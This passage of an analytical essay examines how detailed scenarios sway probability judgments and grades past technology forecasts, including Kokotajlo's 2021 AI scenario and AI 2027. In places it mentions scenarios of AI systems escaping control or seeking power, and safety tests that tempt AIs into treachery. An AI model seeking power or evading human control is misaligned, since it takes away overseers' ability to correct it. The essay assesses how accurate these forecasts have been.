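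The exercises most affected the people Tetlock calls foxes, who draw on many ideas and distrust grand theories. Hedgehogs, who explain most things by one big idea, more easily dismissed stories that did not fit it. This was an exception to the book's main finding that foxes predict better. The same openness may explain both results, since people who readily learn from events may also learn too readily from stories about events that haven't happened. Collins reports in *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment* that after a surprising outcome, foxes changed their beliefs by about 59% of the amount that probability theory required, compared with 19% for hedgehogs.

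When the experts' probabilities add up to more than 1, some of them must be too high, but the total isn't enough to tell which ones. The experts may not have overrated secession, even though Quebec is still part of Canada. Sovereignty lost the 1995 referendum by only about one percentage point, and an expert who raised their estimate of secession after imagining it in detail may have been closer to the truth than one who had never taken it seriously.

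### Imagining and explaining

Imagining an outcome can make it seem more likely, even to people who already knew it could happen. Before the 1976 American presidential election, John Carroll asked some people to imagine that Gerald Ford had won and others to imagine that Jimmy Carter had won. In results published in 1978, he found that people thought a candidate was more likely to win if they had imagined his victory. The exercise gave them no new evidence about the election, because Carroll had chosen which victory each person imagined.

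Koehler reviewed many experiments of this kind in 1991 and concluded that people who imagine or explain an outcome temporarily treat it as true. They then interpret the evidence on that assumption and stop looking for other explanations, and some of the added confidence remains after the task. This may affect a scenario's writers more than its readers, because the writers can spend months explaining how one future comes about. If Koehler is right, they should also try to explain how the opposite could happen.

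### When detail corrects an estimate

The Istanbul result has an interpretation more favorable to scenarios. Perhaps many of the forecasters who saw the plain question did not think of an invasion of Poland, one of the likelier causes of a break. In that case 0.14% was too low, and reading about the invasion reminded the other forecasters of something important. The two averages can't both be right, but the experiment doesn't show which was wrong. That no break occurred in 1983 is little evidence either way, because both groups thought a break very unlikely.

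In a medical study by Redelmeier and colleagues, added detail probably improved doctors' estimates. The researchers described a young woman with pain in the lower right of her abdomen to 59 hospital doctors. Half of the doctors gave probabilities for gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above", which got 50% on average. The other half saw a list that also named appendicitis and two other conditions. These three and "none of the above" got 69% in total, and gastroenteritis got 16%, compared with 31% on the short list. Pain in that place is a classic sign of appendicitis, so the short list had probably led some doctors to neglect a diagnosis that deserved a high probability.

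The best argument for writing scenarios about unfamiliar dangers is that people who have never pictured how an AI system could get out of control may put the chance near zero only because nothing comes to mind. Brenner and Koehler, in *Subjective Probability of Disjunctive Hypotheses*, explain that when people judge one possibility, they lump the alternatives together, which makes the evidence for the alternatives seem weaker and the possibility they are judging seem more likely. If that possibility is "life goes on much as before", a scenario about an alternative can restore some of the weight it lost. Tversky and Kahneman agree that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is feasible, but they object to using them as the main way of estimating probabilities.

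Experiments can partly settle whether a particular scenario has corrected an estimate or inflated it. Suppose a third group in Istanbul had read that the Soviet Union might invade Poland, and had then estimated the chance of a suspension from any cause. If the first group had merely overlooked the possibility of an invasion, the third group's answer should have been at least 0.47%. An answer near 0.14% would have meant that the second group's figure came from the appeal of the story. Asking people beforehand to list the ways a disaster could happen would also help. Someone who has already listed a route doesn't need a reminder of it, so if a story about that route raises their estimate without adding new evidence or arguments, the rise is probably inflation.

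Another test is to compare the scenario with alternatives described in similar detail. Redelmeier and colleagues advise doctors to compare possibilities this way, and readers of an AI scenario could do the same with accounts of how companies or governments prevent the disaster. If their estimates then return to where they began, the scenario had seemed more likely because it was the only one described. Forecasters can also check that their probabilities for all the outcomes add to 100%. *Better forecasting*, by Collins, describes a large forecasting tournament in which the training in scenario development included this rule. But if a forecaster meets the rule by scaling every figure down by the same proportion, the probabilities may still be wrong relative to one another.

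Only outcomes can show whether added detail makes people's estimates more accurate. Redelmeier and colleagues could tell that the physicians in Tel Aviv had overestimated the probability of each of the heart patient's four prospects, because the medical literature reports how often such patients die. For political or technological questions, researchers could give detailed scenarios to a random half of the forecasters in a group, ask everyone for the probabilities of many events that might happen within a year or two, and compare the two halves' Brier scores. If those who read the scenarios gave higher probabilities to dramatic events and scored better, the detail would have corrected a real neglect of those events. There is no record of outcomes for human extinction, so the results would be useful there only to the extent that scenarios affect people's judgment of extinction in the same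 way as their judgment of near-term events.

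## How detailed technology forecasts of the past turned out

Many technology forecasts named years that have since passed, so their outcomes are known. Researchers and bloggers have graded hundreds of them, reporting success rates for individual forecasters from 3% to 100%. Much of that range comes from differences in how the graders chose forecasts and what they counted as a success.

### How graders score an old forecast

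A sample of past predictions is fairer if the grader chooses the documents or forecasters before looking at the results, then includes every prediction specific enough to check. Collecting the predictions that people still quote will mostly turn up spectacular hits and famous blunders. Even the fairer sample leaves out the vaguest claims, so its success rate describes only the clearer part of what forecasters wrote.

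Vague wording also makes forecasts hard to grade. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins 2018), a study for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, used fixed definitions. "Several" meant four to ten, "significant" meant more than 15%, and "likely" counted as a claim that the event would happen. The study did not count statements that something "may" or "could" happen as forecasts. Other graders leave such choices to each judge. In 1949 the science fiction writer Robert Heinlein predicted that a continent-wide radar net with an electronic "brain" would control all aircraft. The research firm Arb first marked this as correct, then changed it to ambiguous after a reader objected that it was a complete miss.

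Graders also have to decide how to score forecasts that come true late. Suppose that in 1990 an engineer forecasts that electric buses will carry most of a city's passengers by 2000. They carry 45% in 2000 and pass 50% in 2003. Under a strict rule that the whole claim must be true by the stated year, the forecast scores 0. Mullins allows an error of 30% of the time between the forecast and the predicted year, which is three years here, so the forecast scores 1. A grader who gives partial credit for what existed in 2000 might give it 0.5.

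Mullins's allowance grows with the horizon, so a forecast made in 1970 for 2000 could still succeed if the event happened nine years late. Under Mullins's rule, a forecast also fails if the event happens too early. If the buses had passed the halfway mark in 1995, the engineer's forecast would have failed under this rule but succeeded under the strict one.

Finally, if a forecaster gave no probabilities, a grader can count hits but can't check calibration or calculate a Brier score. A high hit rate may then mean only that the forecaster chose safe predictions.

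### Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations

In *The Year 2000* (1967), Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. Some writers call Kahn a father of scenario analysis. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (2002), Albright had a panel grade the list and found that fewer than half of the forecasts were good and timely.

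In his own assessment of the book, *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (2016), Open Philanthropy's Luke Muehlhauser reports that eight experts independently rated every forecast from 1 to 5. A 1 meant a remarkable prediction that had come true, a 2 meant a good prediction that had come true, a 3 meant that the innovation might still happen, and a 5 meant that the expert wondered what the forecasters had been thinking. A forecast counted as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower, and about 45% did.

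This rule was strict. If seven experts gave a forecast a 2 and the eighth gave it a 3, the average was 2.125 and the forecast failed. Innovations that arrived late also counted against Kahn and Wiener. But many of the failures were not close. The panel gave some of its best ratings to satellite broadcasts direct to people's homes and the pervasive use of computers in business, and its worst to human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining and excavation.

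About 80% of the forecasts about computers and communication were correct, compared with about half or fewer in every other field. Albright argues that computing technology was already getting steadily better and cheaper in 1967, so forecasters could extend a visible trend. Falling costs also let more people experiment, which helped keep the trend going. This explanation is plausible, but Albright arrived at it after seeing which field had done well, so it needs support from other forecasts.

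Muehlhauser adds that Kahn and Wiener were hugely overconfident. They wrote that a responsible person could argue for the "great likelihood" of each innovation, and that they themselves would probably agree with 90–95% of these estimates. This could mean that they expected 90 to 95 of the innovations to happen, or that they gave 90 to 95 of them a good chance, perhaps 65% to 90% each.

Muehlhauser prefers the first reading because the book has a second list, of 25 "less likely" innovations, which Kahn and Wiener described as even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. That means odds between 1 to 5 and 5 to 1, or probabilities between about 17% and 83%, so he infers that they considered everything on the first list more than 83% likely. That inference is a little too strong, because the second list could be less likely on the whole even if some of its items were as likely as some on the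 first. But about 45 successes would be too few even if Kahn and Wiener had meant a probability of 65%.

Muehlhauser points out that nobody asked other experts in 1967 to judge the same innovations, so there is no baseline for telling whether 45 out of 100 shows any skill. Pervasive business computing, for example, may have seemed either obvious or bold to an engineer at the time.

### Methods and time horizons

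Mullins studied a much wider range of forecasts. Open Philanthropy chose 17 documents published between 1964 and 2000 by organisations such as the United Nations, NASA and the Club of Rome. One contained no original forecasts, and the other 16 yielded 761 usable ones with horizons of at least ten years. Mullins's team established the outcomes of 435. Of those, 152, or about 35%, came true within the allowed time.

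| Forecasting method | Forecasts graded | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantitative trend analysis | 80 | 38 | 48% |
| Qualitative trend analysis | 37 | 15 | 41% |
| Models | 109 | 41 | 38% |
| Gaming and scenarios | 133 | 40 | 30% |
| Asking experts | 61 | 10 | 16% |

The remaining 15 forecasts used other methods, which had too few cases to judge. Forecasts from numerical trends did better than those from scenarios or experts by more than chance would easily explain. But the methods were used on different questions. Almost all the expert forecasts came from one 1964 RAND study, and more than half the forecasts about the economy came from gaming and scenarios. The economy had the worst record of any field, with 17 successes in 91 forecasts, compared with 56 in 135 for population and 47 in 128 for technology. Scenario writers may have done badly partly because they attempted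 harder subjects.

The success rate was about the same at every horizon, at 34% for forecasts of ten years, 33% for 11 to 20 years and 36% for longer ones. But Mullins's rule allows a larger error at longer horizons, three years at a horizon of ten years and nine at a horizon of thirty, so the similar rates don't mean that forecasters could date distant events as precisely as near ones.

An earlier study by the same firm found that 38–39% of technology forecasts succeeded at horizons of up to ten years, but only 14% at longer ones, according to *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* by two US Army researchers, Kott and Perconti (2018). Both studies used the 30% rule. The earlier one compared short forecasts with long ones, while Mullins compared long forecasts with one another, so the decline in the earlier study is compatible with Mullins's results. The success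 rates are harder to reconcile, since Mullins found 37% for long-range technology forecasts, more than twice the earlier 14%. The choice of documents may explain much of the difference, because Open Philanthropy picked its documents partly for their analytical rigour.

Mullins also concludes that every method beat uninformed guessing, which would succeed 21% of the time. The figures don't support this for experts, whose success rate was 17% with a few extreme errors removed from the data. The statistical test assumed that each method was at least as good as guessing and looked for strong evidence that it was worse. Finding no such evidence doesn't show that the method was better. Trend analysis, models and scenarios did clearly exceed 21%, but that baseline comes from picking years at random. A comparison with the forecasts of a well-read amateur in 1970 would have been more useful.

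### What the military forecasters got right

Kott and Perconti report a much higher figure. The 81 forecasts for 2020 that they studied had an average final score of 0.76, on a scale from 0 for "not true at all" to 1 for "entirely true". The forecasts came from five sources of the 1990s: a news magazine article, a think-tank report, a book by a defence analyst, an Army planning project and a novel. Ten senior scientists employed by the Army rated them, and each forecast received between 4 and 10 ratings. When the experts disagreed, Kott and Perconti chose the prevailing view, with special weight for the most knowledgeable, instead of averaging the ratings.

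Kott and Perconti counted a technology as a full success if, in any technologically developed country, a complete system had passed its tests and demonstrations, had been offered for sale, or had been used even experimentally. They chose this standard because armies often wait for a war before they buy new equipment in quantity, and they wanted to judge the technology separately from the politics. The standard makes sense for planning research. But a robot scout in one army's field trial scores the same as a robot scout in every battalion, so the standard is less useful for judging how well the forecasts would have told a reader in 1995 how armies would fight in 2020.

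Some of Kott and Perconti's other choices made their assessment of the forecasts stricter. They removed conditions such as "if research makes enough progress" and turned each cautious statement into a flat claim that the technology would exist. The sources also contradicted one another, so at least one forecast had to be wrong. One source predicted that no ground or air platform would have laser weapons, while two others predicted aircraft with lasers that could destroy other aircraft.

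Kott and Perconti describe their score of 0.76 as far higher than the 14% from the earlier study of technology forecasts. Much of that gap could come from differences in the scoring rules. Under Kott and Perconti's rules, a forecast succeeded if the technology arrived 15 years early, and could earn half a point if the technology half worked. Under the 30% rule, both forecasts could fail. Kott and Perconti also offer a third measure, by which 89% of the forecasts were correct because they named research directions that had advanced and still attracted investment. A forecast can pass that test even if nobody has built the system it described.

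Comparisons within the study are more informative, because the same graders applied the same rules to every forecast. The 38 forecasts about sensing, computing, communication and command averaged 0.87, while the 43 about weapons, vehicles and protection averaged 0.65. Albright had found the same pattern with a different panel and with forecasts made about thirty years earlier. Kott and Perconti consider the reasons for it "far from obvious", but finding it in both studies makes it less likely that Kahn and Wiener were just lucky about computers.

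They also point out that they did not count technologies that nobody had predicted, which may be a more serious limitation. A forecaster could score well on a list of twenty improved missiles and still miss the invention that decides the next war. Grading only the predictions people made can't reveal such omissions, and the other studies share this problem.

### The dispute over futurists

Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, argued that advanced AI could make this the most important century for humanity. Critics replied that people are bad at predicting the distant future. Karnofsky responded in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* by looking for past thinkers who had made many predictions about technology but were not famous for being right. He chose the "Big Three" of science fiction, Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, because he vaguely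 remembered the phrase and searched for it online.

Arb collected 475 files, about a third of the three writers' non-fiction, and ignored their novels and stories. It marked each prediction as correct, incorrect or ambiguous. It also rated each one's difficulty from 1, for something already generally known, to 5, for something that no existing trend suggested. Most predictions had no clear date, so Arb usually gave them the average horizon of the same writer's dated ones. The results for predictions at least 30 years ahead were:

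| Writer | Correct | Incorrect | Ambiguous | Correct, leaving out ambiguous | Same, for difficult predictions (4 or 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 48% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 58% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 6% |

Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein together had a success rate of 44%, which falls to 37% if ambiguous predictions count as wrong and rises to 52% if they count as right. Asimov wrote in 1964 that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, and that people would use their telephone screens to study documents and read books. He also expected ground vehicles to travel increasingly a foot or two above the ground. Karnofsky calls Asimov's record impressive and Heinlein's bad, places Clarke's between them, and considers the three records "fine" overall. Arb itself concluded in *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance* (Leech, 2022)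 that the writers "weren't great, but weren't terrible either".

Dan Luu reaches a much harsher conclusion in a blog post about futurists' predictions. He started with Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and judged that everyone he picked from it had a poor record. He gave Ray Kurzweil a success rate of 7%, Michio Kaku 3% and Patrick Dixon 10%. Others, such as Buckminster Fuller, had made few predictions that Luu could check, and he found almost none that were right. Alvin Toffler and John Naisbitt were mostly too vague to score.

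Part of the disagreement comes from the samples. Futurists may become famous because they make startling claims, which usually turn out wrong. The Big Three became famous for their fiction, so their predictions should be less extreme. But readers may have lost interest in writers whose imagined futures soon looked silly, in which case the Big Three would be better predictors than the average science fiction writer of their time.

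How predictions are graded matters at least as much, as Kurzweil's record shows. The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis credited him with 86% accuracy on a list of 147 predictions, counting 115 as correct and 12 as essentially correct. Luu checked the same list and got 7%. Karnofsky cites two further assessments of predictions Kurzweil made in 1999. In these, the predictions for 2009 were true about as often as false, and false predictions for 2019 outnumbered true ones by almost three to one. Karnofsky calls this record somewhere between "mediocre" and "fine".

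Graders can disagree even when they use nearly the same rules. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer had a language model extract and score predictions from one of Asimov's newspaper articles, using much the same scale as Arb. The model matched ten of Arb's predictions and gave seven of them the same score. Its scores were generally harsher. Ten predictions are a very small sample, and nobody has shown that the model's judgments are better than Arb's. But if three scores in ten can change under almost the same rules, a ten-percentage-point difference between two forecasters from different studies means little.

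Karnofsky and Luu also apply different standards. Karnofsky asks whether thoughtful people can make interesting predictions that have a reasonable chance of coming true. He accepts that past forecasters were often overconfident, but treats this as a separate fault. Luu wants to know which methods deserve trust, so he examines the reasoning as well as the result. For example, Dixon correctly predicted in 1998 that people serious about protecting their data would store copies online. But he reasoned that a local copy would need thousands of floppy disks, when larger portable disks and tape were already in use. Luu thinks a forecaster who is right for a bad reason is unlikely to be right again.

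Luu makes a similar complaint about Kurzweil's 2001 forecast that within ten years medicine would add more than a year to life expectancy every year. Kurzweil wrote that the gain was already almost half a year per year. According to Luu, it was about 0.3 years worldwide and 0.2 in the United States, and growth in life expectancy had been roughly steady or slowing since 1950. Kurzweil had rounded the gain up and then assumed it would accelerate.

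Luu also found better forecasters. He gives the programmer Steve Yegge a hit rate of 50% and praises the early leaders of Microsoft for their general vision. He attributes their success to deep knowledge of their own field. But he chose these people from memory because they had decent records, and he admits that this may bias the comparison. A fair test would also count knowledgeable people who were wrong. The economist Bryan Caplan scored 100%, mostly by making very conservative predictions and betting against other people's bad ones, so a hit rate means little without some measure of how difficult the predictions were.

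Karnofsky is right that these records don't justify dismissing all long-range predictions. He also argues that his claim about AI would deserve to be taken seriously even with a record like Heinlein's, and that modern AI forecasters work much harder than the Big Three did. The second point has little support in the historical data. The United Nations and NASA presumably put more work into their reports than Asimov put into a newspaper article, yet the reports in Mullins's sample succeeded only about 35% of the time. The comparison is rough because the rules were different, but it gives no sign that extra effort greatly improves accuracy. Luu sees the same optimistic rounding in present-day forecasts of the far future.

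It is also hard to tell good forecasters from bad ones in advance. On difficult predictions, Asimov was right 10 times out of 21 and Heinlein once out of 17, but a reader in 1965 did not have these results. The average record of a group is therefore a better guide to an untested forecaster than the record of its best member.

### Capability, timing and social effects

Forecasters have predicted technology's capabilities better than its effects on the economy or culture. Arb scored these two kinds of prediction separately. Asimov's success rate was 73% on capabilities and 32% on effects, Clarke's was 51% and 40%, and Heinlein's was 41% and 19%. The combined rates for all three writers were 51% and 35%. Mullins's poor results for economic forecasts are consistent with this, although many of those forecasts had nothing to do with technology.

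A forecaster can be right about a falling price and wrong about what people will buy. Dixon noticed that telephone lines were getting cheaper, but wrongly predicted that by 2005 people would have a huge number of them at home. Kott and Perconti's sources also made many predictions about how armies would fight in 2020, but the study left these out, so its figure of 0.76 doesn't cover predictions about the effects of the new weapons.

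Among forecasts of technological capabilities, those about information technology have the best record. This is mildly encouraging for AI forecasts, as long as the trends they extend continue. But Kurzweil and Kaku both relied on computing trends and expected too much. Luu recalls that semiconductor engineers already knew around 2001 that the fastest improvement could not last, and that smaller transistors would soon stop bringing the usual gains in speed. Anyone who looked only at the past trend would have missed this.

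Mullins concludes that long-term forecasts are equally likely to be too early or too late, but this finding covers only the 236 of 423 forecasts in the main analysis whose events have a known date. Of those 236 events, 152 fell within the allowed period. The other 187 forecasts have no date, in many cases because the event never happened, so the finding leaves out the most over-optimistic forecasts. The apparent balance is therefore weak evidence against the idea that surprises delay events more often than they speed them up.

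Some of the predictions counted as "late" may have been misread. Forecasters in the RAND study predicted that soldiers would use a light, rocket-type weapon by 1984, although the bazooka had existed since 1942. Mullins's team suspected that it had misunderstood the forecasters. Such cases may show that nobody can now tell what the experts were predicting, rather than that the experts were too cautious about dates.

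### Claims taken out of their stories

Most of these forecasts were single statements, and almost none were full scenarios. When a source did tell a story, the graders judged individual predictions from it. Kott and Perconti drew 12 of their forecasts from Ralph Peters's 1991 novel *The War in 2020*, but they graded its weapons and ignored its plot. Arb excluded fiction. Mullins's "gaming and scenarios" category contains separate claims from scenario exercises, so its 30% success rate applies to those claims and doesn't show how often a whole scenario came true.

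Mullins also split compound predictions in two and excluded causal ones of the form "because of X, Y will happen". These rules make grading easier, but they remove the links that turn a list of events into a scenario. A forecaster who correctly predicted both an oil shortage and a recession would get two successes, even if the shortage did not cause the recession.

Kahn and Wiener did write scenarios, which were the main subject of *The Year 2000*. They called the central ones "surprise-free projections" because these assumed that current trends would continue without a shock. But they warned that a long period without surprises would itself be very surprising, and that such a projection could be "'most probable' and still be quite improbable", with a probability well under 1%. Muehlhauser therefore graded none of the scenarios. He thinks that if the world of 2000 had roughly matched one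 of them, that would have been modest evidence for the method.

One study that Kott and Perconti cite did use the word "scenarios". In 1981, forecasters considered 18 possible developments in mental health care and predicted that nine would occur and nine would not. Thirty years later, 13 of the 18 predictions (72%) had proved right. Someone tossing a coin would do at least that well about 5% of the time. But each scenario received a single yes or no, so the result doesn't show whether the forecasters could predict a sequence of connected events.

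The historical success rates are most useful for judging one step of a scenario at a time. A claim that computers will reach a certain capability deserves more initial trust than a claim about how governments will respond, and either claim deserves less trust if it includes a precise date. Multiplying the rates would not give a probability for the whole scenario, because the studies did not measure how the steps depend on one another.

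Counting correct claims can also hide the most important error. A story about an AI disaster might make ten claims and get nine right, including those about faster chips, new products and competition between companies, but wrongly predict that people lose control of the systems. It would score 90%, well above Kahn and Wiener's score, although its main conclusion was false. Anyone who grades *AI 2027* has to decide how much weight to give such a claim.

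## How the detailed AI scenarios have fared so far

Daniel Kokotajlo wrote or co-wrote two detailed AI scenarios that can now be compared with events. He wrote *What 2026 looks like* alone in 2021, more than a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. *AI 2027*, which he wrote with colleagues, came out in April 2025, and its most dramatic events are set in 2027 and later. By November 2026, readers could check nearly all of the first scenario but only part of the second.

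### Kokotajlo's scenario of 2021

Kokotajlo wrote the first story, *What 2026 looks like*, for a workshop on scenarios of this kind. He wrote a history of 2022, then a history of 2023 that assumed everything in the first had happened, and continued year by year to 2026. He fully expected the real world to diverge from the story quickly.

Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, went through the results with him. These are the main predictions they discussed:

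| Prediction | Year in the story | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Training a leading model costs over $100 million, and revenue covers it | 2023 | Both came true |
| The United States restricts chip exports to China | 2024 | It did so in 2022 |
| Companies don't train substantially bigger models, and the chip shortage eases | 2024 | Companies trained some bigger models, and the shortage got worse |
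| AI propaganda increases greatly, and political groups end up on separate technology | 2024–2026 | Mostly didn't happen |
| Developers improve answers by running models for longer instead of enlarging them | 2025 | Largely came true |
| AI plays the board game Diplomacy well | 2025 | It did so in 2022 |
| Safety researchers tempt AIs into treachery, then argue about the results | 2025 | Came true |
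| AI assistants arrive, and hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots | 2026 | Came true, with more users than predicted |

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by one of that scenario's co-authors, says Kokotajlo "got it all right" before listing some exceptions. This is too generous. Under the 30% rule that Mullins applied to older forecasts, a prediction made in August 2021 for mid-2024 could be off by about ten months and still count as correct. The chip restrictions came about twenty months earlier than predicted, so that prediction would count as a failure, as would the one about success at Diplomacy.

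The most impressive part of Kokotajlo's scenario is the order of the technical steps. He expected programs that predict text to become chatbots, then to reason in writing before they answered, then to work in groups that check one another's output. He says he asked at each stage what the obvious next use of the technology was, and that he was lucky with the exact years. He wrongly expected companies to get there by training language models on games, when they actually used problems in mathematics, coding and web research. A grader who marks each claim separately would count the prediction of agents as correct and might never notice that he got the cause wrong.

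Kokotajlo's worst errors were about chip plants and AI propaganda. Companies built new plants more slowly than he predicted, and he still isn't sure why propaganda had less effect than he feared. Earlier forecasters were also better at predicting capabilities than social effects. But Kokotajlo disputes that he exaggerates how fast AI spreads, because he predicted hundreds of millions of chatbot users for 2026 and now counts billions.

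The essay is famous partly because it succeeded. The summary of *AI 2027* that Manuel reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum lists "previous forecasting successes" among the things that informed the new scenario, and a failed essay would not have been on that list. Suppose thirty people had written stories about AI in 2021 and each had a 5% chance of doing this well by luck. The chance that at least one would succeed is 1 − 0.95^30, or about 79%, and people in 2026 would interview the writer who succeeded.

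Kokotajlo anticipated part of this objection. In 2021 he challenged future critics to produce an equally detailed story from the same year that had turned out more accurate. That is a fair reply to someone who only points out his errors, but it doesn't address the possibility that he was lucky. Grading every story from his workshop by the same rules would be a better test. Without such a test, the essay is decent evidence that Kokotajlo understood where language models were heading, but much weaker evidence that detailed scenarios usually come true.

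### What *AI 2027* predicted

*AI 2027* has less of a selection problem, because it became famous before anyone knew how accurate it would be. It follows a fictional company called OpenBrain, which leads the race to build artificial general intelligence. In the 2025 chapters, AI agents that run errands are unreliable and few people use them, while agents that write code begin to change programmers' work. In early 2026 AI automates much of the coding at OpenBrain, and in mid-2026 China's government combines its AI projects to catch up. A superhuman coder, an AI that outperforms the best human programmers, arrives in March 2027. It speeds up AI research so much that superintelligence follows by the end of the year, and the story then splits into two endings.

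The writers called all this their best guess, but their median forecasts were later than the scenario's dates. According to Astral Codex Ten, Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2027 to 2028 by publication, though he still thought 2027 the single most likely year, and his colleagues' medians fell later in the 2020s or in the early 2030s. Eli Lifland, one of the main writers, put his median for the scenario's central event, the superhuman coder, at 2030, about three years after its date in the scenario. The group's statistical model gave December 2028.

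They gave some of the details much lower odds. In the story, the AIs come to want power and other things useful for almost any goal as ends in themselves. Lifland, speaking from memory, told AXRP that the group had given this outcome a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%. He thinks an AI's exact goal is so hard to predict that any specific guess is unlikely to be right.

### The writers' grades for 2025

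In February 2026 the AI Futures Project graded its own scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). It estimated a "pace of progress" for the numerical predictions, where 1 means reality is keeping up with the scenario and 0.5 means it is moving half as fast. For example, OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the scenario came out. In the scenario, the leading company reaches $500 billion about two months later, in June 2025, but OpenAI took about six months, until October. By that simple measure, the pace was about a third.

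Overall they put the pace at roughly 65%, which they calculated by grouping the predictions into categories and averaging the categories. Taken individually, the 15 predictions had a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. They preferred the lower figure because seven of the 15 were about computing power ("compute"), and they are less uncertain about how much compute companies will have than about what AI can do with it.

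That choice is reasonable and less favorable to the scenario, but it makes a large difference to the projected dates. In the scenario, the rapid climb to superintelligence begins around the start of 2027, 21 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, those 21 months become 32, and the climb begins at the end of 2027. At 84%, they become 25, and the climb begins in May 2027.

The individual results were mixed:

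- **Software bugs.** On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, the best score in the story rises from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best real score was 74.5%, a gain of 2.5 points instead of 13. Forecasters in a separate survey also expected faster progress on this test.
- **Revenue.** OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the $18 billion in the story.
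- **Length of tasks.** METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, estimates how long a task an AI can complete at a given success rate, measured by the time a skilled person would need. At an 80% success rate, this "time horizon" grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central curve from the writers' model, but at 0.66 times the pace of the curve on a graph they had shared, which contained an error.
- **Help with AI research.** The writers judged that AI was speeding up research less than in the story, mainly because they had lowered their estimate of how much it was already helping in early 2025.

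Both time-horizon figures are legitimate. Readers in April 2025 saw the faulty graph, so 0.66 is the better grade for what the writers told the public, while 1.04 is a grade for what they had meant to say.

The blog Second Thoughts objected that the 65% relied on benchmarks and data centres, while the figure for AI's help with research was only 17%. One of the scenario's writers replied that nobody can observe this quantity directly, and that the figure was low mostly because the writers had changed their minds about the starting point. That explains the low figure, but the takeoff in *AI 2027* happens because AI speeds up AI research, so the prediction that mattered most for the later chapters was also the one the writers could measure least well.

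The writers thought most of their qualitative predictions were on pace. Personal-assistant agents appeared and struggled to find users, and coding agents took off. But OpenBrain has a lead of three to nine months in the scenario, and the writers put the real gap between the top American companies at zero to two months. They also admitted that one long passage, on how companies train models to follow written rules, was already true when they published it.

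*Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), an outside check from that autumn, reached a similar verdict. It found every prediction for August 2025 essentially fulfilled by the end of September, and described progress as about a month behind the scenario. Covering five months of the scenario in six months is a pace of about 83%, which is closer to 65% than "about a month behind" suggests. The check also concedes that these predictions were the easiest to verify.

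### The 2026 chapters and the year's events

The writers graded the scenario again in August 2026 and put the pace at roughly 70–90% (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). Part of the rise from 65% may come from a change in what they graded, because they had dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions (including the big miss on SWE-bench Verified) and the late-2025 compute predictions. Leaving out old items makes sense for measuring the current pace, but it means the two figures aren't directly comparable.

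They considered the early-2026 chapter, "Coding Automation", very accurate. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) offers some outside support. It also found that agents had done well in coding and research but poorly with consumers, and it quoted the head of Anthropic's coding product, who said in January that AI wrote "pretty much 100%" of the company's code. But he was describing his own product, and a company can have AI write nearly all its code without working much faster.

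The mid-2026 chapter, "China Wakes Up", was less accurate. The writers saw no sign that the Chinese government had merged the country's AI projects or made a great effort to acquire compute. Some of the chapter's background was closer to reality. By one index, Chinese models seemed to be about four months behind, compared with six in the story. The writers also doubted that the leading American companies were as secure as OpenBrain. Their largest error was about how much the public would care about AI, although they wondered whether they had chosen the wrong survey to measure it.

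Revenue has grown faster than in the scenario, where the leading company reaches $55 billion a year by 2026. You and Bye (2026), in *An update on AI’s most important number*, put OpenAI's annual rate above $40 billion in August and reported that Anthropic's had more than tripled in the first quarter, from $9 billion. If the single source for Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (August 2026) was right, Anthropic's annual rate had passed $55 billion by the end of July.

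Then in November METR published a report on Anthropic that changed the writers' view of the whole scenario. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company and concluded that progress there was very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of help from AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was therefore speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which would put this measure five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive version of their model had put the probability of such a speed-up by November at less than 4%.

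All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. This would be an AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Lifland's median estimate had previously been around 2030.

There are good reasons to be less confident than the scenario writers are. METR's own range was 1.3 to 3. Mother Jones reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, so outsiders can't check the result. It also reports that OpenAI found only a small increase in its own rate of progress on a similar measure. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, adds that part of Anthropic's gain came from catching up with its rivals, and cites two economists who found that higher spending seems to explain much of the acceleration. Zvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, thinks the writers were right to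 move their dates earlier but still puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at under 50%.

Naam's main evidence comes from figures OpenAI and Google have published on how often AI succeeds at their employees' real work. Naam calculates that, at an 80% success rate, AI can handle tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The original *AI 2027* curve is more than a hundred times higher than these figures. Grading the scenario this way is a little unfair, because the curve described METR-style test tasks and the writers had said that real work might be much harder for AI. But the superhuman coder in the story has to do real work. If the gap between tests and real work keeps growing, as Naam believes it is, a scenario could match every test result and still predict the takeoff much too early.

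### The dispute over the timeline model

*AI 2027* came with a statistical model that forecast when the superhuman coder would arrive, partly by extrapolating METR's time horizons. The blogger titotal criticized the model in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), mainly because one version assumed that each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before.

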